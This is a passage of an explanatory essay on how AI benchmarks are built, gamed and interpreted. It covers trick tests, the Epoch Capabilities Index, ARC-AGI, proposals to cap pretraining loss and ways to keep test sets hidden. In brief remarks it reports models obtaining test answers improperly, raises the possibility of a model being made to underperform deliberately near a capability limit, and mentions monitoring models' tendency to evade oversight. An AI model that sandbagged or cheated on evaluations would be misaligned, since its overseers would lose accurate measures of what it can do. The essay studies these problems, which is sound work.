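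Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that treats versions of the same question as related. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy. The new questions generally contained larger numbers, and after the researchers allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared under every other prompt format they tried. The other models may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points.

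The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, since its performance no longer dropped when it could write a program to do the calculations. Gemma 2B did better when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation the researchers could find was that they had learned patterns from their training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all the models.

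In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the kiwi test on two recent Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and on the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting remarks in the same style. With all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets had been "reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total. With the remaining remarks, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is within the range of chance.

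Better models can't be the whole explanation, because this version of GPT-4o was current when Apple published its paper. In that paper, its accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. The result suggests that ambiguous questions may have caused much of the original drop, though confirming this would require testing on Apple's own questions. The filter may also have removed some remarks that were clearly irrelevant but unusually tempting, which a trick test needs. The kiwi question is not very ambiguous, since smaller kiwis still count as kiwis.

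### Shortcuts that ordinary tests reward

Despite these problems, targeted tests can find faults that an ordinary benchmark misses. If most questions in a test set allow the same shortcut, adding more questions like them will not reveal that a model relies on it.

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, were relying on shortcuts. In the standard training set, a second sentence that used only words from the first usually did follow, so a model could do well by checking for shared words. The researchers built a test called HANS, in which this shortcut and two related ones gave the right answer for half of the items and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the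 second sentence is in the first.

The researchers tested four models, including BERT, that had done well on ordinary questions. All four were usually right when the shortcut worked, but in most cases they scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when it didn't. This pattern is much better evidence that the models relied on the shortcut than a low overall score would be. A model that was confused by the format or bad at reading would have failed on both halves, whereas these models failed where the researchers had predicted. Adding similar sentences to the training data greatly improved the results, so the shortcut came at least partly from what the models had learned and was not a fixed limit of their design.

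CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, turned this approach into a general procedure for testing language software. Testers list the abilities a task needs and write three kinds of test for each. The first kind is a simple question that any competent system should answer. The second changes a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a person's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. The third makes a change that should change the answer in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the system rate the review as more positive.

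Each test produces a failure rate. Commercial programs for judging whether a text is positive or negative nearly always failed on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", while the model RoBERTa rarely did. A team that had already tested its commercial product extensively found new faults in the product by using CheckList. In another study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as people who did not.

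A developer can use a model's failure on a trick question without settling whether the model lacks an ability, because the fault needs fixing either way. A hundred quick trick questions may help the developer more than one careful score. Someone who wants to tell the public what a model can't do has to rule out other explanations for the failure first.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was reacting to small movements of the questioner, and that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer. More tests by questioners who knew the answers would only have strengthened the impression that the horse could do arithmetic.

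A model can also pass because it remembers the answer. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests that its questions were slightly easier, but the models scored lower. One likely explanation is that more of the 2024 questions were in the training data. Without the human results as a control for difficulty, the drop could have been explained by a harder contest in 2025.

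The scoring program can also accept wrong answers. The Checker Jumping program, as Utsho and colleagues print it, accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, although the rules allow jumps only over the opposite colour. A model could therefore pass with an illegal solution. People who blame a faulty checker when a model fails should be equally willing to look for faults when a model passes.

### How to run a fair trick test

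Suppose a tester believes that a model uses the numbers in a question without considering what they mean. Before running any tests, she should write down what she expects and what result would prove her wrong. Her prediction also has to differ from what other explanations would lead her to expect. "Accuracy will fall on longer questions" does not, because simple slips would also cause that.

She then needs control items that match the trick question in everything except the feature she suspects. For Oliver's kiwis, she could vary only the remark about Sunday:

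| Remark about Sunday's kiwis | Correct total | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | The model has trouble with the basic problem |
| Some were a bit small | 190 | Any extra remark distracts it |
| Five were a bit small | 190 | It uses a number that has no bearing on the total |
| Five were rotten, and he threw them away | 185 | It ignores remarks that do matter |

The last version matters because a model that ignored every remark would pass the first three. If the model gets the other versions right but often subtracts the five small kiwis, the tester has good evidence for her explanation.

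She should also give the questions to people, with the same instructions, worked examples, and rules about notes and calculators as the model. If many of them subtract the small kiwis too, the wording is probably at fault, or people share the weakness. Neither GSM-NoOp nor its 2026 re-test included such a comparison, so the argument over which remarks were ambiguous rests on judgments by researchers and other models.

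Each question needs several wordings. When Długosz and colleagues changed the prompt format, Llama 3 8B gave many empty answers, which are better evidence of a problem with the format than of poor mathematical ability. A failure that persists across ten natural wordings is much harder to attribute to any one of them. Testers should choose the wordings in advance and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, they could keep rewording the question until the model failed.

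Finally, she should publish the failure rate, the number of attempts, and the failure rate on the control items. If the model fails 30 of 200 different trick questions and 6 of 200 matched controls, the failure rates are 15% and 3%. The 15% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the margin would be wider if the 200 questions were variations on a few templates. The result would show that irrelevant numbers often mislead the model but that it ignores them 85% of the time, which readers couldn't learn from the kiwi question alone.

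## Measuring general capability when every test is a target

A well-run trick test supports a claim about one weakness. Companies announcing a new model usually make a much broader claim, that it is more capable in general than the last one, and support it with a table of benchmark scores. But developers have often already tuned their models on those tests or trained them on similar tasks, so some of the scores may have risen for reasons other than improved general capability.

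### From a score to "more capable"

Suppose a company's old model averages 60% on ten benchmarks and its new one averages 66%. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of a conclusion from such results as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

M(F) is the measurement, meaning the scores of a set of models F. I is the inference that somebody wants to draw, and A is everything they have to assume besides the scores. A large inference breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. For "more generally capable", they are roughly these:

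| Inference | Claim about the new model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would do better on fresh questions from the same ten tests | The questions are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous |
| Extrapolation | It would do better on other tests of the same abilities | Results hold up across related tasks, data and scoring rules |
| Conceptualization | It is better at mathematics, programming and so on | The tests capture what those activities demand |
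| Theorization | It has more general capability | A plausible theory explains what general capability is, and the tests sample what the theory connects to it |
| Decision | A customer or regulator should treat it differently | The rule for deciding reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the testing researcher Michael Kane, compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one is weak, the conclusion can fail even if the others are sound. Contamination weakens the first inference in the table, and practice at multiple-choice questions weakens the second. The fourth is the weakest, because nobody has a tested theory of what general capability in a language model consists of. Psychologists have worked on theories of human ability for decades and still find these conditions hard to meet, and it is unclear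 whether their theories apply to language models.

A test of general capability can leave out part of what it should measure, such as the ability to work with other people. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as skill at guessing what a question writer wants. Psychologists look for these faults by checking whether a test agrees with other measures of the same trait and differs from measures of other traits. The second check is hard to apply to general capability, because almost any ability could count as part of it. How hard a developer practised for the tests clearly should not count, but outsiders seldom have the information to check whether it affected the scores.

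The company in the example could still make the smaller claim that the new model is better at ten named kinds of task when tested in a stated harness. The first two rows contain most of what that claim requires.

### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "general" ability are assembled much like the museum in a children's book, which has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room of things you find on a wall. Grover, the visitor, finally opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Benchmark makers tend to use whatever data they can easily get, whereas a real test of progress towards general cognitive abilities would use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of those abilities.

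An older example is a public collection of datasets, the most popular of which included measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that many researchers had chased the best iris or mushroom classifier without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. Raji and colleagues argue that DARPA used shared tests to replace grand promises with narrow practical tasks, but benchmarks of general ability now help people make grand promises again.

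Being finite does not by itself stop a test from measuring general capability. A poll of 1,000 people can estimate the opinions of a whole country because the pollster can draw those people at random from a known population. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that intelligence might be good for, so test designers cannot sample those tasks at random, and adding more questions cannot fix that.

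### Why scores rise together

The main reply is that the choice of tasks may matter less than it seems, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that this correlation holds even between tests from apparently different fields, and asks what explains it.

One possible explanation is that companies work on each field separately. If each release comes with new training data for mathematics, for programming and for law, all three scores will rise together even though no common ability connects them. Another explanation is that models have a general ability comparable to IQ in people. The essay suggests that this ability might be something fairly concrete, such as how long a model can keep up a coherent train of reasoning.

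As in the train-before-test study, part of the agreement may also come from comparing very unequal models. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading scores among children of different ages. Researchers could better test whether one ability lies behind the scores by comparing models of similar age and size, or by improving a model in one field and checking whether its other scores change.

Tests that developers could not have prepared for are also informative. AI systems have improved at puzzles that Epoch based on a game it does not name, although probably no one trained them on that game. They also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Neither result would be likely if companies had only made separate improvements in each field. But both tasks have clear right answers, and Epoch considers it an open question how far the improvement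 extends to work that is harder to check.

The correlation is a good reply to the complaint that the tasks are arbitrary, but it isn't evidence about kinds of work that no benchmark contains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

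### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combined 41 benchmarks into one scale in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard test is a better result than 60% on an easy one.

Educational testers solved a similar problem with item response theory, which lets them compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted the approach to AI. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then

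$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. With a = 1, it should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if two units above, and 27% if one unit below.

The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that a is still 1 and test X has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1. If A then scores 50% on test Y, the difficulty of Y must also be 1. Model B has taken only test Y and scored 88%, so its capability is two units above Y's difficulty, or 3. The formula predicts that B would score about 95% on test X. Real scores are not this consistent, so Epoch estimates all the numbers at once, looking for values that make the whole table of results plausible.

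Since November 2026, Epoch has done this with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each number. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one purpose of the change was to better justify the estimates of uncertainty. The model uses only benchmark scores as data, not a system's release date, developer or training compute.

Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale:

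| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper test separates models of similar strength more clearly, but over a narrower range of capability. Models far above its difficulty all score near 100%, and models far below it all score near 0%, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common scale, fall between 10% and 90%.

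### Scores that are too good

Because the formula predicts a score for every model on every test, it can help to reveal targeted preparation. Suppose a model's other results put it at 145. On the ARC-AGI test in the table, it should score about 48%. If it scores 85% instead, it is performing like a model at

$$145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.85/0.15)}{0.21} \approx 153.7$$

which is almost nine points higher than its other results suggest. Some disagreement is normal. But if scores on this test usually land within about ten percentage points of the prediction, a gap of 37 points deserves an explanation. The investigator should work out the prediction without the suspicious score, since including it would raise the model's estimated capability and make the gap look smaller.

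Preparation is only one possible explanation. The model may be especially good at this kind of problem, or its developer may have used a better harness. A new test of the same skill in a different format would help to distinguish ability from preparation, because ability should carry over to the new format, unlike practice at the old one.

A larger problem is that the method cannot detect a developer preparing equally for all 41 benchmarks, because no single score will stand out and the formula will assign the model a higher capability. Epoch AI concedes in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for benchmarks and that the index will then overestimate some models. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would put them further behind the leading companies than the index suggests. Epoch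 also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which protects against companies that publish only their best scores but not against those that practise for the tests.

### What a record of 174 means

Epoch's November 11, 2026 newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Hong reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

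Epoch says that a value such as 174 is meaningless by itself, since the scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Differences between values are meaningful. When one model scores 50%, a model five points above it should score 74% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, or 60% on one as shallow as WeirdML. When Epoch launched the index, five points also corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes people. The time horizon has since become saturated, so nobody can easily check whether the rule still holds. METR's report from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

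A model's index value can also change when the model itself has not. Epoch first put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and later at 169. It refits the whole index whenever new results come in, and it had changed its statistical method between the two estimates. It is therefore safer to compare values from the same edition of the index, and a gap of two or three points may not be a clear lead.

People also use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up, but the answer depends heavily on how they fit the trend lines. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal tests and so is not comparable with Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's results from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from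 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, but this second estimate depends on a jump over just two months.

Even a clear bend in the index does not show what caused it. Many people attribute the recent acceleration to AI agents that help to build new models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the index also fits a different explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration was the same effect of training models to reason, arriving a year later.

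### How a weak model can change the winner

Any single ranking also depends on how its makers combine the tests. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt's 2024 paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examines this by comparing benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

Suppose we rank two models, A and B, on five tests, and the model with the better average rank wins. A beats B on three tests and loses on two, so A wins with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then someone adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tests but ranks between B and A on the other two.

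| Model | Rank on tests 1–3 | Rank on tests 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now wins, although A's and B's answers have not changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, any rule for merging rankings will sometimes let a third candidate affect the order of the other two, unless the rule can override a unanimous preference or lets one voter decide everything.

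Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but the ranking can then depend on how the scores are scaled. Suppose A scores 90% and 30% on two tests, while B scores 80% and 38%. A leads on average, 60% to 59%. If the second test has four options per question, a tester might reasonably rescale it so that guessing counts as zero. Their scores on that test become 6.7% and 17.3%, and B leads on average, 48.7% to 48.3%.

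Neither reversal could happen if every test put A first. So the more a benchmark's tests disagree, the easier it is to change its ranking. Zhang and Hardt found this trade-off between diversity and stability in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that merge rankings. This is a problem for measuring general capability, which seems to require diverse tests. Near-identical tests would give a stable ranking, but only of one narrow skill.

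The ECI's formula handles differences in difficulty better than a plain average does, but it still combines differing results into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the model's original score of 166 by subject. GPT-6 Astra reached 170 on mathematics tests, the performance expected of a model with a general score of 170. On software engineering it reached only 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although Fable 5.1 was two points lower overall. A programmer who relied on the general score would therefore choose the model that did worse on software engineering.

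*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each test-taker. It also includes people, which makes the weakness of a single scale more obvious. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so one difficulty number cannot apply to both. More dimensions describe the results more faithfully, but they don't determine which model is best overall. That depends on how much each ability matters, and a buyer and a regulator may reasonably weigh the abilities differently.

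### Tests meant to be unfamiliar

The tests in these indexes mostly measure what models can already do. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can make a system good at almost any chosen task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, even if it could do little with a new task. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

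The paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, which was the first set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

| Version | What is new | Scores around launch | Later scores |
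|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Each puzzle has an unfamiliar rule | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest; 0% for GPT-3 | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules interact, or a rule depends on context | Below 5% for the leading models | 84.6% by early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions, whose rules and goals the player has to discover | Below 1% for the leading models | 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

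For the second version, the organisers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The third version comes closest to Chollet's definition. It compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, published about six months after the games came out, gives a score of 99.9%.

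Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a different contest that shows why nobody should have read the early scores as a limit. In 2017, 160 teams used surveys of more than 4,200 families to try to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect. To conclude that lives are unpredictable, researchers would have had to rule out that the dataset was too small, that it lacked important facts, or that better methods existed. Similarly, when every current model fails a test, later models may still pass it.

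The high scores are harder to interpret, and the dispute over them began with o3. OpenAI had trained the version it submitted on about three-quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a test of handling unfamiliar problems loses its point if the system has practised on hundreds of similar ones. A defender can reply that the organisers published those puzzles for training, that the scored puzzles were secret and had different rules, and that people also bring years of experience with shapes and puzzles to the test.

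Both sides have a point, because the secret puzzles had new rules in a familiar format. Practice can teach a system how to read the grids and which kinds of rule puzzle-writers like. In 2024, one group trained models on about 400,000 machine-generated puzzles of this type, more than any person could work through. In 2025, the organisers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own colour for each number in its reasoning, although it had been given grids of plain numbers and not told the colours. It had evidently learned about the format in training.

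By Chollet's definition, a score therefore needs to be reported with a description of the practice behind it. If two systems both reach 85%, one after 300 puzzles and the other after 400,000, the first has learned far more efficiently. Companies rarely publish enough to make that comparison, and readers can't tell from GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% alone whether it reflects a general gain in exploring new situations or practice at games of this kind.

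Epoch's undisclosed game avoids part of the problem by hiding the format as well as the questions. Another approach is to measure learning. EBR-bench, which Epoch describes in the same essay, has a model play a long and complicated board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, models played reasonably well at the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition. A developer could raise the starting score by training on the game, but the change in score over repeated games would still show whether the model learns from its own attempts.

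### A measure without questions

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a measure of capability that involves no exam at all. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any of the later training that makes it a useful assistant. For n tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing from 2.5 equally likely tokens.

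Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It improves smoothly, has not saturated, and a developer can measure it on private text that no model has trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

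Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not train models beyond them until they could understand and monitor AI systems well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

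The figures show how much this stage can matter. As Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A Chinese summary of the paper, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives more of the numbers, which use Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
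|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A limit would also change what developers try to achieve. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the delay to find better training methods. They might even try to make their loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so gives almost no probability to any token containing it. If one in a thousand tokens contained that letter and the model gave each a probability of e⁻³⁰,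 those tokens would add 0.03 to its loss, more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The model would appear further from the limit but be about as useful.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none and could be part of a larger set of limits. According to the Chinese summary, Kaplan also wants to watch several things at once, including a model's capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. Measuring capability after training means using benchmarks again. A company that wants customers has a reason to prepare its model for those benchmarks, but if it is close to a limit, it has a reason to let the model do badly on them.

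## Keeping tests for development apart from tests for measurement

Evaluators can separate a benchmark's two jobs by letting developers work with one test and saving another for the verdict. There are six main ways to keep the tests apart, and all of them have leaks and costs:

| Way of separating | What can still leak | Main cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | The questions, to any company whose servers run the model | Outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test | The test's keepers and the companies tested |
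| Freshly written tasks | The material behind the tasks, and their format | Constant writing, and scores that may not be comparable over time | The writers, to keep the difficulty steady |
| One-time competition | Clues in how the organisers prepared the data | A deadline, and no equal terms for later entrants | The organisers |
| Limited submissions | A little information with each score | Slower feedback for developers | The organisers, to spot teams with several accounts |
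| Scheduled replacement | The current version, until its successor arrives | A break in the record | The test's maker, who decides what changes |
| Outside administration | The questions, as with a hidden test | Somebody has to pay for the runs | The outside tester |

### Hidden, fresh and one-time tests

The makers of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam keep some or all of their questions private. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out a gap in this protection. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. The company may promise not to store them, but outsiders cannot check. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to such a model. Under that rule, a tester could use a hidden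 test on a commercial model only once.

Some organisers publish half of a test and hide the rest. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

Private material is also expensive, which can keep a test small. Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses for the benchmark in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), so that models could not have seen the solutions online. The benchmark has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 attempts in all. The leader, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded 38.8% of the time. Repeated attempts average out the model's variability, but they don't make the ten tasks more representative. If Fable 5.1 always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error of its score would be about 15 percentage points.

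Fresh tasks reduce the need for this secrecy. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add questions based on recent material, which a model trained earlier cannot have memorised. Their organisers can then publish the old questions for anyone to check. But a new batch may be harder or easier than the last, and many fields don't produce enough new material.

Sculley and colleagues prefer competitions, in which all entrants face a new task at the same time. On Kaggle, entrants can submit programs that run on a server with no network access. The safest contests use answers that don't exist yet when entrants finish. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. In another, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software faults reported during that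 time.

Even careful organisers can reveal answers by accident. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels, so entrants could work out the answers from the files' timestamps.

A one-time test is also hard to reproduce. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would give up reproducibility if they had to choose, whereas Donoho credits the field's speed to experiments that anybody can repeat. The two views conflict less if the field uses one test that developers can rerun every day and a separate test, which they have not seen, to measure capability. Everyone on the team behind the proposal had worked at Kaggle, which Google owns. A company that refuses to hand over its model can't enter an isolated contest, which rules out many of the models people most want to compare.

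### Limits, replacements and outside testers

Developers learn a little about a test from each score they receive. Limiting submissions, or using a leaderboard like the Ladder that reports only clear improvements, slows this learning but doesn't stop it, so the test stays useful for longer.

Replacing a test on a schedule gives developers a new target before they have fully adapted to the old one. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition replaced version 1.1 of its benchmark with a harder one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that six models scored from 47.0% to 54.6% on the old version and from 23.9% to 45.5% on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed first and second, but SWE-2 fell from third to last.

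Readers can't tell from the new scores why SWE-2 fell. It may have been unusually well prepared for the old tasks, or it may be weaker at large changes. The new reference solutions alter 89% more lines of code on average. Readers can see that the order changed only because they have scores on both versions. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so customers have to trust it not to choose tasks that suit its own product.

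Outside testers can remove differences in set-up that favour one company. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran every model in the same simple harness for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a full run of the coding test SWE-bench by its maintainers because the scores did not come from the companies themselves, but noted that the maintainers seldom update their leaderboard.

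Independent results are scarce, probably in part because testing is expensive. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses a random 50 of 500 tasks to make testing cheaper. With only 50 tasks, the score of a model that solves about 75% of them has a standard error of about six points, which is too large to separate most leading models.

### Why secrecy may not slow saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* compares 60 language benchmarks on 14 properties, such as age, size and whether the answers are public. It measures saturation with an index:

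$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends on the researchers' unusual choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating. MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 questions, which raises its standard error from about 0.7 points to 3.4 and its index from about 0.14 to 0.92. When the researchers used the full n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although their order changed little. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how many benchmarks have saturated than about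 which kinds saturate more.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though that difference alone could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Expert-curated tests were less saturated than others of similar age.

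Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a large effect. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Regular updates did not guarantee protection from saturation either, since the five leading models on LiveBench scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 79%.

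Keeping a test's questions secret probably does little to help it distinguish between models as they improve. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a hidden test. Their developers then train on many similar questions, and the next three models score 94%, 95% and 95%. The test can no longer separate the models, even though no questions leaked. If the questions had been public, one developer might have trained on them and scored 99%, and the test would have seemed to separate the models better. Secrecy prevents that false lead, so it protects against contamination even if it does nothing to keep scores apart when no model has trained on the test questions.

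It doesn't protect against every kind of contamination, however. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five things that can give a model an answer by a route other than the ability being tested:

- the test question itself, in any wording
- the documents its writer used
- later events that settled the answer
- a pattern that many such questions share
- information the model acquires during the test

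Hiding the questions keeps a model from seeing them in advance, but not from seeing the material they were based on. For example, if a private genetics test is written from published case reports, a model may already have read the reports. In 2026, some models being tested obtained answers improperly, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one ranking organisation dropped a coding benchmark as a result.

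### The life of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so other correct fixes sometimes fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) announced a cleaned version of SWE-bench. The company worked with the original benchmark's creators and had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, up from 16% on the original. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which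 would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

The score became a standard part of model launches. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and was confident that only 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed.

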